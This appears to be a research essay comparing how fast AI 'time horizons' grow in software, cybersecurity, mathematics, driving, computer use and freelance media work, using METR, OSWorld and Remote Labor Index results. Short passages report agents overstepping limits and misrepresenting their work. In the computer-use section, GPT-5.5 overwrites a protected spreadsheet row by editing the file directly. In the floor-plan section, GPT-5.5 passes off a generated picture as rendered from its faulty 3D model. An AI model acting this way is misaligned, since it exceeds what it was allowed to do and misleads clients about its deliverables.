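The different success thresholds should matter little, since 80% horizons double about as fast as 50% ones. AISI also removed the difference by recalculating METR's software trend at 80% success for models since late 2024. It found a doubling time of 4.2 months, compared with 4.7 months for its own cybersecurity tasks. Leaving out a single model changes AISI's result by at least as much. This comparison shows no sign that AI is improving at different rates in the two domains.

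Lyptus's figures suggest that time horizons are growing more slowly in cybersecurity than in software, with a doubling time about twice as long since 2024. Lyptus's limit of 2 million tokens per task could explain much of the difference. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the limit was raised to 10 million. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the pace Lyptus measured. AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets, so a fixed limit lowers the newest models' measured horizons most and makes growth look slower. If older models gained nothing from the extra tokens, the doubling time since 2024 would fall from 5.7 months to about 4. The same correction would only reduce the doubling time since 2019 to about 8 months, still longer than software's over the same period.

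The offset is uncertain for the same reason. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours in software and three in cybersecurity. That fourfold gap would be a lag of eight months if horizons double every four months. But a larger token budget more than tripled GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon, so differences in budget may explain most of the gap. AISI's results are also consistent with no gap. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on 16-minute cybersecurity tasks. If success rates fall with task length as they do in METR's data, the model's 50% horizon would be about five times as long, or 80 minutes. On its older software tasks, METR estimated a horizon of 122 minutes for the same model, with an interval of 59 to 252 minutes, which includes 80 minutes.

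Time horizons in cybersecurity and software have grown at similar rates in recent years, as far as anyone can measure. But the two domains are closely related, and METR's software suite includes cybersecurity tasks, so this is weak evidence that less similar domains share a growth rate.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025 METR tried to cover more distant domains without running new experiments for each. It chose nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and find public scores for many frontier models.

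Some of these benchmarks publish results by task or by difficulty group, so METR could estimate both the horizon and the slope. For the rest, METR inferred the horizon from each model's overall score, assuming a slope of 0.6 log-odds per doubling of task length. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 4-minute, 16-minute and 64-minute tasks. A model with a 16-minute horizon should succeed on about 77%, 50% and 23% of them, for an overall score of 50%. A score of 70% implies a horizon of 53 minutes, and a score of 90% implies about 5 hours.

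That last horizon is almost five times as long as the longest task in the example, so it depends heavily on the assumed slope. With a slope of 1.2, the same 90% would imply a horizon of less than two hours. METR acknowledges that many of its horizons lie outside the range of task lengths in the benchmarks, and that the method can be badly wrong for horizons far from the length of a benchmark's median task. On its own software tasks, METR could compare the shortcut with the full calculation, and the two usually agreed within 25% and always within a factor of two.

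METR corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests and also lengthened the human times where people often fail. For example, people completed 72.36% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of operating a desktop computer, so METR divided their times by 0.7236.

As of 2025, time horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and were doubling every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

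These results fit the shared-rate hypothesis only loosely. At the ends of METR's range, a horizon that doubles every 2 months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 6 months grows fourfold. The ratio of the faster horizon to the slower one would therefore grow 16-fold in a year. Much of that spread may be noise, since METR warns that any one benchmark's result is unreliable and emphasizes the overall pattern. The data are consistent with either a common doubling time of about four months or real differences in doubling time of a factor of two or three.

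### Mathematics

In mathematics, such a trend can depend heavily on assumptions about how long people take. METR found that time horizons grew fastest, doubling about every three months, on a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest with 15 questions in 180 minutes. Nobody had timed people on the individual questions, so Thomas Kwa of METR, who had taken the contest four times, assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, with the others spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The shortest would then take about 5 minutes and the longest about 24.

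METR then divided these times by the chance that a strong contestant solves each question, which falls from 98% for the first to 10% for the last. The last question's 24 minutes become four hours, longer than the whole exam. The hardest question now takes about fifty times as long as the easiest, up from five times, so a model that progresses from the easy questions to the hard ones shows a larger increase in time horizon. Counting failures this way is defensible, because a question that most people can't solve is harder than its solution time suggests. But METR left failed attempts out of the calculation for its own software tasks, where people often failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to a model. This difference in method could explain part of the difference in growth between mathematics and software.

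For another mathematics benchmark, MATH, Kwa timed himself on practice questions. The science benchmark, GPQA Diamond, had a different weakness. Longer questions were harder for an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well on them as on short ones. When a model does about equally well on both, its time horizon on the benchmark has little meaning.

Tests in these fields have since become too easy to extend the trends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Comparisons that combine many benchmarks still show differences between fields. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives separate versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index for mathematics and software. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in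 software was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Different companies' models therefore led in the two fields, and the frontier in each partly reflects what one company chose to work on.

### Self-driving

Self-driving was the clear exception in METR's comparison. The horizon of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. METR used a different method for driving, based on the average time between failures, because that average is already a meaningful measure of how long a system can drive. If failures occur at a constant rate, the system has a 50% chance of driving for 0.69 times that average without a failure. The 50% horizon therefore doubles whenever the average does, so the growth rate is comparable with the others even though METR did not fit a slope.

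A time horizon that doubles every 20 months grows about 1.5-fold a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. The ratio between the two would double every five months. Errors in human task times could not plausibly produce a difference that large, so the driving trend is the strongest evidence in the comparison that growth rates differ between domains.

It is less clear what the driving trend implies for other occupations, because driving differs from the other domains in several ways at once. Driving is physical work, and its trend follows one company's specialised system, while the others follow the best general-purpose model from any developer. The driving trend is also the only one in the comparison that does not come from a benchmark. If progress is generally slower on real tasks than on benchmarks, as Naam's figures suggest for research work, driving may look slow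 partly because METR measured performance on real roads. A comparison between real driving and real programming might show a smaller difference.

Physical work seems to start far behind software. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes, about one-sixtieth of its horizon in software. This is a single measurement, so it doesn't show how fast the horizon is growing.

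### Video length and freelance prices

The method fails when longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, and video is the clearest case. On the benchmark Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline, METR calculated that the model's success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. Taken literally, this would be a horizon of more than 16 hours for a model released in 2024, whose horizon in software was far shorter.

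One possible explanation was that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage. METR tested this by running GPT-4o mini on all of CG-Bench, whose 3,000 questions come with notes on which parts of the video are relevant. The success rate fell by only 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, and the uncertainty interval included zero. On a third benchmark, models usually did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds.

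METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the length of the video. A question about an hour-long film and one about a short clip may each depend on three moments. Video length is also a poor measure of how long a question takes a person, who can skip through a film and answer in much less time than it takes to play. Timing people on the questions might reveal a stronger relationship, but METR found no such data.

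The price of freelance work also failed to predict AI success, which is more surprising. Clients should usually pay more for jobs that take longer, but on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with a job's price range. The skills involved are close to those in METR's own suite, where task length predicts success well, and METR still could not explain the result months later. It recommends reporting the share of jobs completed, or of the money earned, instead of a "task value horizon". So wages and prices, which are available for nearly every occupation, can't simply replace timed tasks where nobody has measured how long the work takes.

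### Estimated times and the choice of benchmarks

Even where the method works, task lengths in different benchmarks are based on different kinds of workers. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, OpenAI's annotators estimated how long an engineer familiar with the code would need, whereas METR times people new to the code. Engineers who know the code finish faster, so a model of a given ability will appear to have a shorter horizon on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks. This doesn't affect how fast the measured horizons grow, unless the advantage of knowing the code changes with task length.

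Public leaderboards can also distort growth rates, because they often omit models. The earliest model in the data for LiveCodeBench, the competitive programming benchmark, was Claude 3 Haiku. METR notes that the larger Claude 3 Opus would probably have scored much higher. A trend that starts from the weaker model begins too low and rises too steeply. METR thinks missing data for early 2024 models probably made one of its alternative mathematics trends too steep in the same way.

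The choice of what to measure is a deeper problem, because more careful timing would not fix it. According to METR, benchmark developers, including METR itself, mostly build tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. Existing benchmarks would therefore show rapid growth almost everywhere, even if growth rates varied widely across the economy. Driving, which is measured by failures on the road instead of a benchmark, is the only trend in METR's comparison that avoids this selection effect, and it is also the slowest.

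The comparison is least informative about work that AI does badly. In 2025, METR considered only one benchmark, OSWorld, informative about a domain with very short horizons. METR had no human completion times or model scores for individual OSWorld tasks, and had to assume the slope. It therefore could not tell whether domains that start far behind tend to catch up with the leaders or stagnate.

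## Computer use

Computer use means operating ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. In 2025 METR estimated that AI's ability at computer use was about two years behind its ability at software tasks and improving at a similar pace. Researchers have since published AI results on computer tasks that take people hours, which makes it possible to check whether the gap has closed.

### How models operate graphical programs

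A computer-use agent works in a loop. The model receives a screenshot and outputs an action, such as a click at a given position or some text to type. The scaffold carries out the action and takes a new screenshot, which the model must use to work out whether the action succeeded. In XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, agents could go through this loop up to 500 times per task, with a three-second pause after each action.

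A model can recognise the right button and still click slightly beside it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) illustrates this failure with a smartphone agent. Such misses are becoming rarer. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate items in screenshots of professional software, OpenAI reports scores of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

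Timing is a separate problem, because the screen can change between the screenshot and the click. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a pop-up drifts across a travel-booking page. People close it easily, but although the model locates the close button correctly, the button has moved by the time the click arrives.

An agent that works through code or a command line avoids both problems. It sends exact text and gets exact text back, including error messages, and one script can fill thousands of spreadsheet cells. Most agents can work either this way or through the graphical interface, and models differ in how much they use each. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the graphical interface.

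Bypassing the visible interface has its own risks. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited a workbook's file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed an approval recorded in another program. Across both models' runs, the agents bypassed the interface in about a third of tasks. A computer-use score therefore partly measures coding ability, and it can rise because agents find ways to complete tasks without clicking.

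### Short tasks on desktops and the web

The original OSWorld, released in 2024, has 369 tasks that rarely involve more than one or two applications. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and people completed about 72% of them. Claude scored 14.9% in 2024, according to GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026). OSWorld-Verified, a revised version released in July 2025, fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*.

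| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude, 2024 (original OSWorld) | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% |
| People | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |

Models passed the human score on OSWorld in early 2026. Sonnet 4.6 beat it by only 0.1 percentage points, less than one of the benchmark's 369 tasks. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists GPT-5.4 at 75%, about ten tasks above the human score. By August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Fable 5 well above the human score, in a single run limited to 100 steps and without code or any hidden description of the screen.

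The comparison with people has two weaknesses. The human score comes from the original tasks, and people might do better on the repaired ones. Agents may also have been slower. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of computer-use agents, cites a 2025 finding that agents took longer than people on OSWorld.

There is less data on web tasks. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information online, OpenAI reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Fable 5. These scores leave little room for improvement, and an agent can do much of this work by reading the text of web pages. For Mind2Web, which tests operating websites, OpenAI reports only that GPT-6 Astra with updated software finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither set of results shows how quickly AI is improving at operating websites. OSWorld 2.0 is more informative about this work because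 it includes 31 imitation web services, among them a bank, a team chat and a visa application portal.

### Longer workflows

Agents were less successful on long tasks than on short ones. *OSExpert* (2026) used programs from OSWorld, such as the image editor GIMP and the office suite LibreOffice, but combined several operations into each task. In March 2026, existing agents completed at most about 10% of these long tasks, around the time models reached the human score on the short ones.

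OSWorld 2.0 followed in June, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as in the original. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It must read the reimbursement rules, collect receipts from email and a bank account, find employee details in an earlier report and respond to a message that arrives partway through. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent can earn partial credit for meeting some of them, but it completes the task only if it meets them all.

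| System | Tasks completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (modified tasks and grading) | 41.7% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.8's completion rate was about three quarters lower on the longer tasks than on OSWorld-Verified, where it had scored 83.5%. Its partial score on the longer tasks was much higher than its completion rate because it did many of the steps correctly. Agents typically lost track of a requirement, guessed when they should have asked the user, or submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing errors.

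The last two rows of the table are the developers' own results from later in 2026, taken from Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1, so part of its lead over the June results is uncertain. Partial scores also rose under the standard settings. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists 66.1% for Fable 5 and 70.6% for Claude Opus 5.

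Partial scores also depend heavily on how many steps the testers allow. Yutori lists Opus 4.7 at 20.3% with 150 steps, 39.8% with 300 and 49.1% with 500. GPT-5.5, which can take several actions per step, rose only from 46.7% to 49.5% between 150 and 500 steps, so its lead over Opus 4.7 shrank from 26.4 percentage points to 0.4.

Speed has improved along with accuracy. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It is therefore probably faster than a skilled person on these longer tasks, but its partial score on them was 72.6%, so much of the work still contained errors.

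### Professional projects

The long tasks in OSWorld 2.0 mostly came from trained annotators who had studied the software. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 experts to submit projects they had already completed at work, many of which took days or weeks. The benchmark, led from the University of California, Berkeley, has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. The researchers rejected tasks whose results couldn't be checked, such as designing a new game, but accepted one that involved rebuilding an existing game. Programs compare most deliverables with a hidden reference. Many tasks also have a basic requirement, such as a cutting path that avoids a collision between the machine and the workpiece, and an agent that doesn't meet it scores zero.

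The best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks. Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.0%. The designers sorted the public tasks into three overlapping groups.

| Group | Public tasks | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Fable 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term (partly within reach of current agents) | 67 | 38.1% | 34.3% |
| Full-Spectrum (at least one task from every field) | 55 | 22.7% | 20.9% |
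| Last-Exam (the hardest) | 38 | 0% | 0% |

No combination passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. Only 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit, so lack of time explains few of the failures.

Difficulty with graphical programs does not explain most of the failures either. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 23.3% of the 105 public tasks that agents can attempt using only a command line, almost the same as its overall rate, even though it scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of command-line work. Sun and colleagues found that about three quarters of the Opus 4.7 failures they examined involved misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of professional knowledge. Agents often wrote an improvised script where an expert would have used specialised software.

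Scores also varied widely by field, and an agent that can operate a field's software may still do the field's work badly. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but less than 25% in education.

Finance shows how much of this work agents can do without clicking. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) includes 25 tasks in building financial models, the linked spreadsheets that bankers use to value companies and plan deals. One task was to model a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts from its public filings and write an investment memo. Experts graded ten of the tasks using detailed scoring rules.

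| | Average score | Average hours | Models that needed rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 77.2% | 18.3 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 0.97 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 0.71 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 outscored the human expert on three of the ten tasks. The agents typically built the first version of a financial model in one large block of Python code. Opus 4.6 then opened its spreadsheets to inspect them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never used the graphical interface. FrontierFinance is therefore mainly a test of coding and financial knowledge, although its title calls it a computer-use benchmark. The experts averaged 77.2%, so a partial score in the seventies is close to professional level here but can be far from it on other tests.

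Scores on Agents' Last Exam have risen since the original results. OpenAI lists 48.7% for Fable 5 and 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The Fable 5 figure is more than twice the pass rate that Sun and colleagues reported, so OpenAI's measure probably includes partial credit. In November, OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra scored another 5.2 points higher, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). These gains don't show how many more projects the models finish outright.

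Developers are also training models directly on this kind of work. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes a partnership with a contract-software company to turn its customers' workflows into training tasks. Progress may be slower in specialised programs if no developer has such tasks for them.

### The distance from software

METR's shortcut for converting an overall score into a time horizon, which assumes a slope of 0.6, allows a rough comparison with software. Opus 4.8's 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified implies a horizon of about 18 minutes, after METR's correction for tasks that people fail, and its 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 implies about 20 minutes. Despite the gap between them, both scores are consistent with a horizon of around 20 minutes. Passing the human score on OSWorld-Verified's two-minute tasks is therefore not strong evidence that a model can do the 1.6-hour tasks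 in OSWorld 2.0.

The same calculation for the later systems gives 33 minutes for Simular Sai and 65 minutes for Fable 5.1.

| Date | Horizon in computer use | Horizon in software | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 (METR's estimate) | – | – | 40 to 100 |
| June 2026 | About 20 minutes (Opus 4.8) | At least 12 hours (Opus 4.6, an older model) | At least 36 |
| September 2026 | 33 to 65 minutes (Sai, Fable 5.1) | About 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) | 37 to 73 |

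Computer use seems to have stayed about as far behind software as it was before. At software's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the September ratio corresponds to a lag of 19 to 22 months, close to METR's original estimate. The older OSWorld scores also suggest that the lag has held steady. Claude's score rose from 14.9% to 72.5% in 16 months, a gain of about 2.0 log-odds a year, compared with about 1.8 for software at a four-month doubling time, although the repaired tasks may account for some of Claude's gain.

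These estimates are precise enough to rule out a large difference in growth rates, but not a small one. Software horizons grew about elevenfold between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out 13 months apart. If horizons in computer use had doubled only every eight months, they would have grown threefold, and the gap would now be nearly 150-fold or more. The results are compatible with a doubling time of either three or five months.

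The calculation's weakest assumption is that task length determines difficulty. In OSWorld 2.0, agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, and no model shown completed any longer than 163 minutes. But of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard, often because they required quick reactions or a careful look at an image. OSWorld 2.0 concludes that time-horizon trends from software apply only partly to computer use. Agents with an average horizon of an hour can therefore still fail at tasks that take a person a few minutes, and those failures may persist even if the average horizon grows as fast as it does in software.

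## Visual design, video, audio and other freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers work that software benchmarks leave out. Its 240 projects range from logos and sound effects to animated advertisements, product models and floor plans. People judge every result, because no program can yet reliably determine whether a client would accept it.

### The projects

Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The freelancers supplied 550 projects. After discarding most of these and adding a few dozen from other sources, the researchers had 240. Each consists of a written brief, the client's input files and the professional's finished work. The median project earned the professional $200, the average was $633, and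 the whole set was worth $143,991.

The researchers left out categories that require physical work, teamwork or contact with the client, and those whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. They also left out desktop software and back-end programming, because evaluators had to be able to view every deliverable in a web browser. They excluded content writing because AI could already do many of the projects. Leaving out writing lowers the automation rate, and leaving out teamwork and client contact may raise it, so the index's 15.8% is not an estimate for freelance work as a whole.

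### How people judge the work

Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's. They can rate it worse and unacceptable to a reasonable client, equally good and acceptable, or better overall. The majority decides, and either of the top two ratings counts as a success. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. Evaluators don't penalize an AI system for small omissions that the professional also made. They spent about 11 minutes per project on average and could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw.

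The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems, because almost every project failed. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers provided better evidence when they re-examined every deliverable that evaluators had passed and regraded 50 randomly chosen projects, finding no wrongly rejected work among the 50. Even so, a sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, which is higher than any agent's success rate at the time.

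The test is stricter than ordinary freelancing in that agents are instructed not to ask questions and cannot revise their work after the client has seen it. A deliverable counts as a failure even if one comment from the client could have fixed it.

### Scores from October 2025 to July 2026

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, lists the scores below, among others. The project counts follow from the percentages.

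| Agent | Results published | Automation rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | By February 2026 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
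| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

Early reports, including Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026), gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had results for only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The missing 22 were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The later figure of 15.8% is consistent with a completed run in which 3 of those 22 succeeded. On 29 July the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) repeated that figure. Neither the Center nor Scale AI appears to have published a newer score, so there is no result for GPT-6 Astra or other models from the autumn.

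The best rate rose about sixfold between the two announcements, which were less than nine months apart. But Manus had produced most of its work in June 2025, so the two sets of deliverables are about a year apart. Over that year the log-odds of success rose by about 2.0, compared with about 1.8 a year for software, at a four-month doubling time, and 2.0 for short computer-use tasks.

That match is weaker evidence for a shared rate than it looks. Manus completed only six projects, so from chance alone the true gain could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.9 a year. The best automation rate would reach 50% in spring 2027 at a gain of 2.0 a year, in early 2027 at 2.9, and around the end of 2027 at 1.1.

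Evaluators can also compare two AI deliverables directly, which lets them detect progress even when agents nearly always fail. Mazeika and colleagues turned these comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and fixed the professionals' rating at 1,000. A 400-point gap means the odds are ten to one that evaluators will prefer the higher-rated side's work. In October 2025 the agents' ratings ranged from 411 to 509, and newer models generally ranked higher. The July 2026 announcement gave only automation rates, so it doesn't show how much the work on failed projects improved.

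### Better models and better set-ups

The testers changed much more than the model between the first results and the latest ones.

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per project | 1 hour by default in the computer-use scaffold | Up to 24 hours |
| Spending per project | Under $30, and $2.34 on average | Up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Few relevant programs installed | More than 30 professional applications |
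| Graphics processor | No special provision | One Nvidia A100 when needed |
| Checking | By the agent itself, if at all | By a separate critic agent |

Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the original set-up probably held models back. They cite the short time limit, the missing software and a command-line scaffold that steered agents towards particular media generators. An agent that made a video with Google's Veo 3, for example, was limited by Veo's trouble with rendering text. The scaffold also affected GPT-5, which completed four projects from the command line and two when it operated a desktop.

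Some of these limits mattered less than one might expect. Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 completed only nine projects even after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software.

The cleanest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which the Center for AI Safety ran in Claude Code with the same tools and a critic. Fable 5 had a larger budget, but mainly because its tokens cost more. It leads Opus 4.8 by 0.73 in log-odds, more than a third of the total rise since Manus, and at least that much of the rise probably came from better models. The rest reflects a mixture of better models and the new set-up. The Center found that the critic improved results but gave no figure for its effect, and it reported no test of an older model in the new set-up.

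A one-off improvement in the set-up would make the trend too steep and the 2027 dates too early. Customers would still benefit, since they can use the same coding agents, but the work might be expensive. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable deliverable would cost about $950, compared with an average price of $633 for a professional's work. The $950 is an upper limit because most attempts should cost less than the cap, but it excludes the cost of checking which deliverables are acceptable.

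### Results by kind of work

Neither the original paper nor the July update gives automation rates by category, so there are no separate trends for design, video, audio, architecture, data analysis and web work. Even a full breakdown would be weak evidence, because 240 projects in 23 categories average about ten per category, and one more success in a category that size would raise its rate by about ten percentage points.

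The available evidence consists of examples from Mazeika and colleagues and from the Center for AI Safety. A dash means they describe no clear example.

| Kind of work | Successes in 2025 | Failures in 2025 | Fable 5 and other models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Sound effects for a retro game, separating vocals from music | Robotic voice-overs | Still unable to transcribe music |
| Graphic design | Logos and advertisements | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes | Some digital art finished in minutes |
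| Video | – | An 8-second video instead of 8 minutes | Smoother animation, better matched to the sound |
| 3D models | – | Poor product animations for a set of earbuds | A much better engagement ring, with crude prongs |
| Architecture | – | Plans that did not match the client's sketches | More accurate plans, still below professional standard |
| Data analysis | Code for interactive charts | – | – |
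| Web and games | Simple web visualisations | Games that worked but looked unprofessional | Still unable to playtest real-time games |

Agents' success varied even within a category. In 2025 an agent could make a logo with an image generator, but a design job that needed several matching files was much harder. Scale AI concluded that agents were good at creating something new from a simple prompt and poor at complex editing or following a detailed brief. In the engagement-ring project, for instance, one agent ignored the client's picture and submitted two new images of rings that did not match each other.

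Across roughly 400 evaluations in 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, corrupted files in 18% and inconsistencies between files in 15%. Some deliverables had several of these faults. More time and a critic should help most with missing parts and corrupted files, and less where the model can't draw or animate well enough.

A comparison with office work suggests that the kind of work matters a great deal. GDPval, OpenAI's test of mostly written and research tasks, also asks experts to compare AI output with a professional's. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on 71% of those tasks, but it completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects. The comparison is imperfect because the model ran at different reasoning settings in the two tests and the freelance projects take people about four times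 as long. Still, human grading alone cannot explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index.

### A bathroom and a floor plan

In one architecture project, a model has to get many things right at once. The client wants a new bathroom and a furniture layout for an apartment, and supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs and extra measurements. The professional reported spending 22 hours on the work.

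In the brief from Mazeika and colleagues' paper, the client wants an accurate computer drawing traced from the scan, along with six furniture layouts and three bathroom designs. Each bathroom design must include at least three realistic pictures and the 3D model used to make them. For the chosen layout, the client also needs plans of the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation. The scan is in metres, but the furniture dimensions have to be in feet and inches.

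All these files must describe the same apartment. If the AI misplaces a wall when it traces the scan, the error carries over into the furniture layouts and the lighting plan. The pictures also have to come from the 3D model, or the client will approve a room that doesn't match the drawings.

GPT-5.5 failed in this way. The Center for AI Safety found that its attractive picture of the bathroom came from an image generator, while its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 produced more detailed models, and Fable 5's floor plan was the most accurate, but the Center says a client still would not have accepted Fable 5's work as finished. As with the ring, the automation rate counts Fable 5's near miss the same as GPT-5.5's faked picture.

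### Why there is no time horizon

AI models' success rate on the freelance projects is no lower for projects that take professionals longer, so the Center for AI Safety could not fit a time horizon, the project length at which a model succeeds half the time. If Fable 5 succeeds on about 16% of projects whatever their length, it has no time horizon. A later model that succeeded on more than 50% at every length would have an unlimited one.

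Estimates of Opus 4.6's time horizon on these projects depend almost entirely on the assumed slope. METR's shortcut, which assumes a slope of 0.6, gives a horizon of about 18 minutes when applied to the median project of 11.5 hours. That is roughly 40 times shorter than the model's 12 hours in software, and is similar to the gap METR found for computer use. With the far flatter slope that Mertens and colleagues found in text tasks, the same score gives a horizon of about a ten-millionth of a second. The 18-minute figure should therefore not be used to estimate how many months design is behind software.

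The flat relationship could partly reflect poor data. Professionals reported their own hours, often as round numbers, and the figures are missing for 16% of projects. Errors like these make any slope look flatter. However, Mazeika and colleagues found a correlation of 0.785 between the logarithms of hours and price, so the reported hours do contain some real information.

The data also include only 38 successes, but that is enough to rule out a slope as steep as the one in software. If a model completed 30% of three-hour projects, METR's slope would predict that it completed only about 5% of 30-hour projects, and a drop that large should be visible even with so few successes. The slope in text tasks would predict a drop to only 25%, which would be easy to miss.

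Length might matter within each kind of work but not across the whole set. Suppose longer projects are harder than shorter ones in both animation and music. If AI is better at the category with the longer projects, combining the two could hide the effect of length. The models' failure at quick music transcription and success at slow digital art fit this explanation. A time horizon for animation alone might therefore make sense, but estimating one would take many more animation projects than the index contains.

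These projects may also take people a long time for different reasons than software does. Brand and Burnham concluded from the ten public projects that much of the time goes into fiddly details. The 3D earbuds and their five short animations took a professional 60 hours, and a custom arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain" took 30. Some of that time is slow manual work that a program can do quickly, so it adds little difficulty for AI. Other details need a trained eye or ear, and a model may fail at them even in a short job.

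Without a time horizon, the best way to measure the lag between media work and another domain is to compare the dates when AI reaches the same completion rate in each. This requires tests with similar standards of success and similar ways of selecting projects, but the Remote Labor Index and METR's software tasks differ in both respects.

### Automated judges

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built the automated judge that overrated newer models. The judge is an AI agent that opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center set the judge's passing threshold to match the combined human verdicts on four earlier systems.

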